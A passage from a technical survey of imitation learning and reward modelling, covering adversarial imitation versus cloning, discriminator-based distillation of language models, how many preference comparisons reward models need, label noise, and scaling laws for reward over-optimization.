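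The proof assumes that every wrong action leads to a bad state, that bad states are inescapable, and that the expert's action can lead from any good state to any other. It also assumes that the learner knows the environment's transition probabilities, although it can estimate them through practice. Walking robots roughly fit this description, since a fall ends the episode. With one demonstration of a hopping robot and 1,000-step episodes, cloning fell 2,543 points short of the expert, while the adversarial method fell 33 short. With ten demonstrations, the gaps were 1,397 and 7. In 100-step episodes, cloning fell 3 points short and the adversarial method 16, a difference within the noise.

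Without these assumptions, matching frequencies can do worse than cloning. For example, suppose a one-step task starts in either of two states with equal probability, and four of ten demonstrations start in the first state and six in the second. A policy that takes the wrong action 20% of the time in the first state matches these frequencies as closely as the expert does. Cloning would make no mistakes, because the demonstrations show the right action in both states. Xu and colleagues show that in longer tasks where the policy's actions don't affect which state comes next, such errors add up in proportion to $H$.

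### Discriminators that penalize success

As in a GAN, the discriminator is trained to label everything the policy produces as fake, including its successful episodes. This hardly matters at first, when the policy nearly always fails. Once the policy succeeds often, the discriminator has to rely on quirks of the demonstrations that have nothing to do with the task.

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the damage in BabyAI, a gridworld where a policy follows written instructions such as going to a yellow key. For each of three tasks, they found how many demonstrations cloning needed for a success rate above 99%, which was between 125,000 and 354,000. They then repeated the training with an eighth and a sixty-fourth of that number. These are the success rates with a sixty-fourth, averaged over three runs:

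| Method | Go to an object (about 2,000 demonstrations) | Find an object by its location (about 5,500) | Put one object next to another (about 3,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 67.3% | 65.2% | 26.8% |
| GAIL | 52.3% | 60.4% | 26.9% |
| GAIL, successes removed from the fakes | 99.5% | 98.2% | 66.7% |
| GAIL, swapped instructions | 98.9% | 96.5% | 98.2% |

Across the three tasks and three dataset sizes, cloning beat ordinary GAIL in seven of nine comparisons. Removing successful episodes from the episodes labeled fake made a very large difference, but this requires the true reward, so it is useful only for diagnosis. The method in the last row pairs each of the policy's episodes with a randomly chosen wrong instruction before labeling it fake, so the discriminator has to learn whether the behavior fits the instruction. A second discriminator learns to recognize finished episodes.

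This remedy needs a dataset with many different instructions, but it does not need adversarial training. In one variant, both discriminators trained only on demonstrations, some with swapped instructions and some cut short, and the policy still reached success rates of 93.1% to 99.4% on the smallest datasets. Much of the benefit seems to come from letting the policy practice while a learned measure of success scores its attempts.

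### Text generators before pretraining

Adversarial imitation once looked promising for generating text. A language model learns to predict the next word of human text, but when it generates text it continues from its own words, so its errors might compound. From 2017, several groups tried to avoid this problem, called *exposure bias*, by training text generators against discriminators, and they reported better samples.

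Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, pointed out that many of these comparisons measured quality but ignored diversity. Changing any language model's *temperature*, a number that divides its raw scores before they become probabilities, trades quality against diversity. A lower temperature makes likely words even likelier, so the samples get better but less varied.

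In one common test, a fixed network produces the training text and then scores a generator's samples by how improbable they are under that network, so lower is better. Four adversarial generators scored between 6.91 and 8.74. A model with ordinary likelihood training, which is cloning applied to text, scored 9.40 at the normal temperature of 1 but 5.50 at a temperature of 0.4. At a temperature near zero, it scored 4.58 but produced a single sequence over and over.

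Caccia and colleagues compared adversarial text generators with a model trained by maximum likelihood over a range of sampling temperatures. They built their own adversarial generator from the best published ideas and gave it 300 trials to find good settings, six times as many as the likelihood model got. On news text, the likelihood model had better quality at every level of diversity. At a temperature of 0.8, it beat LeakGAN, a leading adversarial generator, on both quality and diversity. Its samples overlapped more with real text in sequences of up to five words (0.32, against 0.27 for LeakGAN), which indicates higher quality, and less with each other (0.41, against 0.51), which indicates more diversity. Overlap is a crude measure of quality, but measures based on separate language models gave the same ranking.

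Diversity fell sharply as soon as adversarial training started. The best adversarial generators were first trained extensively on likelihood and used the lowest learning rates, so they probably stayed close to the policy they had already learned by imitation. Exposure bias seems to have done less harm than the difficulty of learning from a discriminator. This may be partly because a badly chosen word doesn't ruin the rest of a text the way a fall ruins the rest of a robot's run.

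*Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019) narrowed the gap without any likelihood training. Its generator did slightly better than a likelihood model on one measure that combines quality and diversity, but its samples appeared less diverse on another measure.

### Pretrained language models as discriminators

A discriminator built from a pretrained language model doesn't have to learn the language from the demonstrations. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) used such discriminators to train small student models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model that provides only text output. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts. The discriminator started as a copy of the student and learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the student's, using the same Bradley-Terry loss as a reward model. Both models had one epoch of warm-up,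 in which the student learned to copy GPT-5-Chat's answers, then two epochs of adversarial training.

GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, graded answers to 500 held-out prompts. The teacher scored 51.7.

| Student | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | With a discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
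| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 |

The discriminator added 0.5 to 1.6 points over fine-tuning here and 0.8 to 2.2 points on three other sets of prompts, where fine-tuning sometimes made the student worse. In almost all comparisons, human judges preferred the discriminator-trained student's answer more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time. Length may explain some of this, since both human and automated judges often favor longer answers. The 14-billion-parameter student's answers averaged 439 tokens with a discriminator and 319 with fine-tuning, while the teacher's averaged 329.

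The discriminator also needed a warm-up and had to keep learning as the student trained. Without the warm-up, the 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 on the main test and 47.7 on the others, below the 49.2 and 48.3 of plain fine-tuning. When Chi and colleagues froze a trained discriminator, the student began exploiting it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the learned reward depends on which student answers the discriminator trains against, and adds persistent comparisons to stabilize it. According to *SODA* (2026), fine-tuning remains the default for this kind of distillation because it is simple and stable.

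*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) reports larger margins on tasks that benefit from reasoning. A single model acts as both policy and discriminator. As the discriminator, it reasons about an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, then says which is the expert's or declares a tie. The results for the first two tasks are accuracies. For poetry, they are the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the human poet's.

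| Task and size of dataset | Model size | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | With a discriminator | With a true verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic puzzles, 131,000 | 1.5 billion | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Math problems, 103,000 | 1.5 billion | 29.6% | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| Math problems, 103,000 | 7 billion | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems, 40,000 | 7 billion | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

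The discriminator accounts for only part of these margins. Fine-tuning taught the models to answer straight away, while the discriminator-trained models could first reason for up to 2,048 tokens. When limited to 256 tokens, the discriminator-trained model solved 33.1% of the arithmetic puzzles, fewer than the fine-tuned one. On the math problems, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on expert answers together with its own reasoning reached 48.6% accuracy, which reduces the discriminator's lead from 15.2 points to 8.9.

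The lead also depended on a store of the policy's past answers, which supplied half of the discriminator's training comparisons and kept it from forgetting. Without that store, the policy cycled through tricks that had fooled the discriminator before, and the smallest model's accuracy on the math problems fell to 35.4%, about the same as with fine-tuning. On poetry, the rewards oscillated even with the store, although quality improved overall.

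Both sets of experiments used far more demonstrations than the robot studies, and neither varied the number. Pretraining probably reduces how much data a discriminator needs, as it did for images of faces, but these results don't show whether a discriminator would still outperform fine-tuning with only a few hundred demonstrations.

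## How many comparisons does a reward model need?

The experiments with language-model discriminators used tens of thousands of demonstrations and never varied the number. In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of different sizes and found that those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Their labels were free of noise, so a developer who relies on human judges probably needs several times as many. A reward model with a better starting point may need fewer.

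### A floor at about 2,000 comparisons

The policy was a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 model fine-tuned on human demonstrations of instruction following. The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter critic that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The policy generated pairs of answers to the same instruction, and Gao and colleagues always labeled the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained critics of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on some or all of the rest. They then optimized the policy against these critics and graded the results with the gold model.

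With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the loss on held-out comparisons stayed close to 0.69 for critics of every size, which is the value for a critic that scores every answer the same. Using a critic trained on so little data to choose the best of 1,000 answers barely raised the gold score. Above 2,000 comparisons, all the critics improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. But the larger critics needed nearly as many comparisons as the small ones before they began to improve. Gao and colleagues note that this contradicts other findings inside OpenAI and may be an artifact of their setup.

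A small dataset also means few training steps, and the critics might simply have needed more of those. The repeated passes mentioned earlier were a test of this explanation:

| Training data | Loss on held-out comparisons | Highest accuracy this loss allows |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 | 56% |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 | 57% |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 | 64% |

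The last two rows have the same number of training steps, so the shortage was of data. I calculated the accuracies myself, assuming that the critic is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives a 60% chance of winning do win 60% of the time. If such a critic's accuracy is $\epsilon$ above chance, its loss is at least $2\epsilon^2$ lower than the loss from guessing at chance.

Because the loss depends on the square of the lead, a critic that improves steadily can seem to make no progress at first. For linear classifiers with scarce data, the lead grows roughly as the square root of the number of comparisons. If the same is true here, four times the data should quadruple the drop in loss. The observed drop grew 5.4-fold. The threshold may therefore be less abrupt than it looks, and 2,000 comparisons may be roughly where a slowly growing signal becomes large enough to notice.

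Gao and colleagues also suspected that two critics with the same held-out loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether that loss came from a larger model or more data. Their results weakly supported this. If they are right, a developer can learn a good deal from a critic's held-out loss before optimizing anything against it.

### Where the gain disappears

The effect of optimization on any single question is erratic. One instruction in the study was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter critic, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, which raised the critic's score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

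Averaged over many questions, the gold scores followed smooth curves. Gao and colleagues express them in terms of $d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the reference policy. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how much optimization helps at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly over-optimization reduces that gain. Both coefficients depend on the method and the critic. More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimization, but the coefficients changed less regularly with the amount of data than with the size of the critic. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) has since fitted a joint law for data and KL divergence, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

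The study doesn't report a break-even point, but we can deduce one from the curves. Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak, and setting $R$ to zero gives break-even:

| | Best-of-N | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance $d$ at break-even | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |
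| KL at break-even, relative to the peak | 4 times | $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times |

The coefficients cancel in the last row. A better critic has a later peak, and its break-even point moves out in proportion.

For best-of-N, quadrupling the KL divergence takes enormously more computation. If a critic's peak comes at 2 nats (N = 19), best-of-N would break even with a single draw at 8 nats (N ≈ 8,100). If the peak comes at 6 nats (N ≈ 1,100), breaking even would take about 72 billion draws. So with a reasonably good critic, best-of-N will become too computationally demanding to run long before it does worse than a single draw. Reinforcement learning lacks this protection because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, so the divergence keeps building up.

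These ratios come from fitted curves, which may not hold so far out. The evidence is better for best-of-N, where Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it is probably wrong near the start, although the alternatives they tried extrapolated worse. Both curves also fall without limit, so neither can hold indefinitely for a bounded measure of quality.

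The curves depended surprisingly little on the policy. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

### How human-preference critics grow with data

With human labels, a critic improves slowly after the first few thousand comparisons. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that each doubling of their summarization data, up to 65,000 comparisons, raised the critic's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, ten more points would take about 550 times as much data. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic released HH-RLHF, which became a standard dataset, with about 160,000 human choices between chatbot answers. In 2023, Meta found that the critic for its Llama 2 language model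 was still improving at 2.9 million comparisons.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, compared four public datasets by training critics of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on parts of each and testing them on held-out comparisons from the same source. The benefit of more data varied widely between datasets. Critics reached 95% of their final accuracy with 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF, but needed at least half of SafeRLHF, a dataset about harmful requests. Larger critics gained less from each doubling of the data.

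On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. The subject of the comparisons mattered more than their number. In one case, 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF gave a better result than 140,000 from HH-RLHF.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used far more comparisons in *WorldPM*, which they drew from votes on internet forums. They paired answers to the same question and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. In a preliminary trial, they trained one 7-billion-parameter critic on 800,000 pairs from Reddit and another on 800,000 from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The Reddit critic predicted the choices of chatbot users 55.1% of the time and the StackExchange critic 62.8%, so a critic trained on a huge dataset can still perform close to chance if the data come from an unsuitable source.

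They then trained critics of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs and tracked the loss on 12 test sets. The benefit of more data depended on what the test measured:

- On answers with planted errors, or fluent answers that missed the question, the loss fell steadily at all three sizes.
- On questions with a checkable answer, such as math and programming, the smallest critic didn't improve on any test. The 7-billion-parameter critic improved slightly on two and got worse on some harder ones. The 72-billion-parameter critic improved on all of them.
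- On subjective preferences, the loss soon leveled off or even rose, whatever the size of the critic.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the subjective result to style. Length and formatting affected their critics' scores less as training went on, while many human and AI judges continued to reward both. After they corrected for style, the 72-billion-parameter critic did better than the 7-billion one on most subjective tests, but more data still didn't help. The best amount of data also depended on the judge. When the 72-billion-parameter critic picked the best of 256 answers, its results peaked after 600,000 pairs on a benchmark whose AI judge favors long answers, but improved until 10 million on one where answers are supposed to be concise.

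Almost from the start of these training runs, the critics were right 82% of the time when the preferred answer was longer, but only 57% of the time when it was shorter. The first figure barely changed after that, while the second rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. A critic trained on few comparisons may therefore get most of its accuracy from favoring longer answers, which an optimized policy can easily exploit.

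### What label noise costs

Gao and colleagues' labels always agreed with the gold model, whereas human judges make mistakes and disagree. Flipping a fraction $p$ of the labels at random weakens the training signal by a factor of $1-2p$, just as judges' mistakes shrink a critic's measured lead in a test. As long as $p$ is below one half, enough data can still teach the critic the right order, but it takes $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many comparisons. We can express this as an *effective sample size*, the number of clean comparisons that would be about as informative as $n$ noisy ones:

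$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx n\,(1-2p)^2.$$

| Labels flipped | Clean comparisons equivalent to 10,000 noisy ones |
|---|---|
| 10% | 6,400 |
| 23% | 2,900 |
| 30% | 1,600 |
| 40% | 400 |

The 23% row corresponds to the 77% agreement between labelers and researchers that Stiennon and colleagues reported. At that noise level, a threshold of 2,000 clean comparisons becomes about 6,900 noisy human ones. This estimate is rough because the formula works best for weak signals and assumes that mistakes are equally likely on every pair.

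Shen and colleagues also use the term "effective sample size", but they studied noise experimentally, by flipping labels in the four datasets. They found little effect on accuracy until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. With 30% flipped, the critics kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy.

Keeping 90% of a critic's accuracy is a bigger loss than it sounds, because guessing at random is already right half the time. A critic that falls from 70% accuracy to 63% has lost about a third of its lead over chance. Most of the tolerance for flipped labels also seems to come from having spare data, which a developer with 2,000 comparisons doesn't have. By the formula, flipping 30% of the labels is like throwing away 84% of the dataset, but critics trained on HH-RLHF got most of the benefit of the full dataset from only 10% to 25% of it.

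As Shen and colleagues added noise by flipping more labels, the critics' predicted probabilities also moved toward 50%, a change that accuracy doesn't measure. This improved their calibration, and for one dataset the average gap between predicted and actual win rates fell from 0.183 to 0.086. It also brought the scores of good and bad answers closer together, which slows policy-gradient training but doesn't affect best-of-N.

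Real judges disagree most on pairs that are nearly tied. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, point out that most datasets have one label per pair, so a 55–45 preference looks the same as a unanimous one. Collecting enough labels to estimate each preference would be far too expensive, since a near-tie takes almost 100 labels to estimate within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

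Their alternative is to train a first critic on all the data, discard the pairs whose two responses it scores similarly, and train a second critic on the rest. To check the idea, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF twelve times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original label 83% of the time on the fifth of pairs with the largest score gaps, and less than half the time on the fifth with the smallest. Training on the filtered data worked as well as training on all of it, and sometimes better. But the first critic in these experiments was trained on over 100,000 comparisons. With 1,000, its score gaps would be mostly noise, and the filter would discard pairs almost at random.

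### Choosing which comparisons to collect

A developer who hasn't yet spent the labeling budget can choose which pairs to label instead of filtering them afterward. Developers usually collect every comparison on the reference policy's outputs and then train the critic once. They can instead work in rounds, collecting new comparisons on the improved policy's outputs each time.

Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement-learning curve to estimate what this could bring. If $k$ rounds each cover a distance of $d/k$, and each new critic is as good as the first, the total gain is

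$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta \log k).$$

In effect, every round repeats the gain of the first, so the peak is $k$ times as high and comes at $k^2$ times the KL divergence. They acknowledge that this can't continue forever. The result also assumes enough new labels in every round to keep the critics equally good, so it doesn't show that more rounds are worthwhile when the total number of labels is fixed.

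Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated the human judge with a critic that was based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and had learned from human feedback. Their method updates both the policy and its own critic after every 64 comparisons. The policy's critic includes 100 small extra networks with different random starting weights, which tend to give different predictions where the critic has seen little data. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, and the judge compares the pair for which these predictions vary most.

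In one example, the prompt is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral". If all 100 networks predict that two responses are equally likely to be preferred, their predictions don't vary, so the rule gives the pair low priority even though the responses are evenly matched.

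This method matched the usual procedure with fewer than 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000. Part of the improvement came from updating as the data arrived, and more came from choosing informative pairs. Earlier methods of this kind had collapsed partway through training, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant to every training signal. They also project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons, but this extrapolates a fitted curve well beyond the data. The judge was simulated, so the tenfold saving also needs to be tested with people.

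### Can pretraining lower the threshold?

The critics in the 2022 study were pretrained on language but not on judging answers. Several groups have added a stage of *preference pretraining*, in which the critic trains on cheap comparisons before the expensive ones. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2021 that critics learned more from small sets of human comparisons, about 5,000 in their experiments, if they had first trained on forum votes.

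Wang and colleagues repeated this on a larger scale. They fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter critics on three public datasets, starting either from an ordinary language model or from the critic they had trained on 15 million forum pairs. The table gives the accuracy without and with this pretraining:

| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users' preferences | 64.8% → 66.7% | 65.1% → 66.9% | 68.1% → 68.9% |
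| Correct math answers | 69.9% → 77.2% | 72.8% → 78.2% | 79.4% → 83.0% |
| Correct code | 60.8% → 69.3% | 67.3% → 70.2% | 72.2% → 73.5% |
| Fluent but flawed answers | 83.1% → 89.8% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 87.9% → 87.5% |

On all four tests, the pretrained critic with 7,000 comparisons outperformed the ordinary one with 100,000. Pretraining generally helped least with 800,000 comparisons. The datasets also differ in quality, and trained annotators labeled the smallest one carefully, so we can't use the table to calculate how many comparisons pretraining replaces. Pretraining clearly helps a critic learn more from the same number of comparisons, but the experiment starts at 7,000, above the threshold of the 2022 study, so it can't show whether 500 would be enough.

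In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a critic without votes. Their method, POLAR, trains the critic to recognize whether two texts come from the same language model. One model continues a passage twice, another continues it once, and the critic learns to score the pair from the same model higher than a mixed pair. They generated 3.6 trillion tokens of training data from 184 models and checkpoints. They then fine-tuned the critic on human rankings, so that it scores an answer by how well it matches a good reference answer.

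To isolate the effect of pretraining, they fine-tuned other critics on the same rankings without it and used each critic to train an 8-billion-parameter policy. These are the policy's average scores on 20 benchmarks:

| Critic | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Rankings only, no reference answers | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Rankings only, with reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
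| Pretraining and rankings, with reference answers | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pretraining added 3.2 points with the smaller critic and 2.4 with the larger. The critics without it had predicted human preferences competitively, so testing only preference accuracy would have missed most of this difference. The reference answers also helped, but someone has to write one for every training prompt or get it from a stronger model. The answers were not enough on their own, since a policy fine-tuned directly on them scored 56.4, no better than before. The rankings stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows that pretraining produces a better critic from a given set of labels, but not how many labels it saves.

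Some developers still rely on large datasets. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) assembled 40 million comparisons, with people guiding AI judges, and kept 26 million after curation. On average, its 1.7-billion-parameter critic outperformed the best earlier 70-billion-parameter critic.

Work from 2026 trains critics without preference labels. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) extends a method by Fan and colleagues (2026) from text to models that handle both images and text. The original method treats the continuation of a web page as preferred and continuations from elsewhere in the training batch as rejected. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains critics to grade each step of a solution without labeled steps or checked final answers. These critics can be worse than the best supervised ones at finding the exact error, but they are competitive as verifiers and as a source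 of reward for training.

If these results hold more widely, a reward model might need no training labels for qualities that a language model can already recognize. It will probably need some for the tastes of a particular group of users, which the language model has no way to predict. Even a critic trained without labels needs some for tuning and testing. The multimodal study, for example, used a labeled benchmark to choose which layer of its network to read the reward from.

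## How far can a reward model be optimized for a given amount of data?

A reward model trained on more comparisons can be optimized further, but the 2022 curves don't give a formula for how much further. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their law, the KL divergence worth using grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and the largest possible gain grows with the square root of that logarithm. The law sets an upper limit on what any method could achieve, and a particular critic may fall far short of it or do harm, depending on where its errors are.

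### A ceiling on the gain

The law comes from a very simple model. There is a fixed stock of possible responses, and the true reward of each is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response has a probability $p$ of being relevant to a given prompt. A developer collects $M$ comparisons, choosing the pairs without knowing the rewards or which prompts will come up. The reference policy picks a relevant response without regard to reward, so it earns $\mu$ on average. The optimized policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the reference policy can be at most $K$ nats. Aouad and colleagues prove that its gain is then at most

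$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The limit involving $K$ holds for any amount of data. Under the reference policy, the chosen response's reward $r$ is a draw from the normal distribution, so the average of $e^{t(r-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for any $t > 0$. By a standard inequality, the average of a quantity $f$ under a policy $K$ nats away is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the reference policy's average of $e^f$. With $f = t(r-\mu)$, this gives $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ and choosing the value that makes the bound tightest, $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$, which is the gain a perfect critic would achieve.

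The limit involving $M$ applies however large $K$ is. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses and give no information about any others, whose expected reward remains $\mu$. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared responses are relevant, and the policy can do no better than return the best of them. Let $Z$ be the amount by which that response's reward exceeds $\mu$, or zero if it doesn't. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(r-\mu)}$ over the relevant compared responses, so its average is at most $(1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. Choosing the best $t$ again bounds the average of $Z$ by $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

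For $p = 0.01$, the formula gives these values. The useful KL divergence is the point beyond which the ceiling stops rising.

| Comparisons | Useful KL divergence (nats) | Best-of-N with the same divergence | Ceiling on the gain (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.6 | N ≈ 13 | 1.8 |
| 2,000 | 3.7 | N ≈ 110 | 2.7 |
| 20,000 | 6.0 | N ≈ 1,090 | 3.5 |
| 200,000 | 8.3 | N ≈ 10,900 | 4.1 |

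Increasing the data from 2,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 50%. But the useful N grows almost in proportion to the data, so ten times as many comparisons would justify drawing about ten times as many samples.

The proof of the ceiling would hold even if the developer knew the exact reward of every compared response, which is more than comparisons reveal. Aouad and colleagues show that comparisons are enough to achieve the ceiling's growth rate. They choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compare every pair, which reveals their full ranking. For each prompt, the policy takes a random subset of up to $e^K$ relevant responses from this list and returns the highest-ranked one. If $p$ stays fixed while $M$ and $K$ grow, the gain eventually comes within a factor of $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling. The same result holds with noisy labels if the policy ranks responses by the share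 of comparisons they won.

With realistic amounts of data, the gap is much wider. At $p = 0.01$, 200,000 comparisons are enough to rank 632 responses, of which about six are relevant to any one prompt. The best of those six is about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with a ceiling of 4.1. 2,000 comparisons are enough to rank only 63 responses, and most prompts have at most one relevant response among them. Comparing 2,000 separate pairs would work better, because about 40 of the 4,000 responses would be relevant to a given prompt, and returning one that had won its comparison would gain 0.56 standard deviations. More efficient designs could gain more, but would probably fall far short of the ceiling of 2.7.

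### Testing the law

In the model, a comparison gives no information about responses it doesn't involve. Real reward models generalize to new responses, so $p$ has to stand for how well the data carry over from one prompt to another. A developer can't look up $p$, and the table above is only an illustration. But an experiment can test how the gain grows with $M$.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and the gold model judged 300 pairs per prompt. They trained critics on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons and ran best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, or about 8 nats. For each critic, they recorded the highest average gold reward at any N, then fitted the curve $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ to these peaks. They repeated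 this with tilting, using the same responses. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation that the curve explains:

| Critic's parameters | Labels | Best-of-N | Tilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Exact | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Exact | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The pattern persisted even when noise reversed about a third of the labels. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted much worse. For the smallest critic, with exact labels and best-of-N, the $R^2$ was 0.57 for $M$ and 0.80 for $\sqrt{M}$.

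The evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest critic, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990 for exact labels and 0.954 for noisy ones. With exact labels, the square root fitted significantly better for the two larger critics. If the two curves match at both ends of this range, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. With either curve, each tenfold increase in data adds a roughly similar amount to the gain.

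Since $a$ can take any value, the curve would fit equally well if every gain were smaller by the same amount. The $R^2$ values therefore don't show whether datasets as small as 600 comparisons produced a worthwhile gain. The law also has no threshold like the one near 2,000 comparisons in the 2022 study.

Training made one pass through the data in batches of 600 comparisons. At the low end of the curve, a critic with 600 comparisons therefore received a single weight update, based on two prompts, while a critic with 300,000 comparisons received 500 updates, based on 1,000 prompts. Part of the growth may come from longer training or more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues report no check like the repeated passes in the 2022 study.

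Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL budget grow as $\log(pM)$ and warn that a faster increase risks over-optimization. But the critic in their model scores each response at its posterior mean, so optimizing against it can't lower the expected true reward. In the experiment, they used the gold model to find the best N after the fact. The fits describe the peak true reward for each critic, but not where the peak occurred or how far the true reward fell afterward. A developer who follows the budget with an ordinary critic could already be past the peak.

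### Errors where comparisons are scarce

To find out when a critic does harm, we need to know which responses it misjudges. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analyzes reward models of the form $\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features and training adjusts only their weights $\theta$. The features can be the outputs of a language model's last hidden layer. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun puts $d$ at 4,096 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama model.

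Zhu and colleagues proved that, with probability $1-\delta$, fitting the Bradley-Terry model to $n$ comparisons gives weights $\hat\theta$ that satisfy

$$\lVert\hat\theta - \theta^*\rVert_{\Sigma} \le c\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\theta^*$ contains the true weights and $c$ depends on the range of the rewards. The left side is the critic's root-mean-square error in predicting the difference in reward between two responses, averaged over the pairs in the data. The bound therefore guarantees accuracy on pairs like those already compared. It allows large errors on any feature that rarely differed within a pair.

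Their example of the damage this can do has four possible responses:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| C | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

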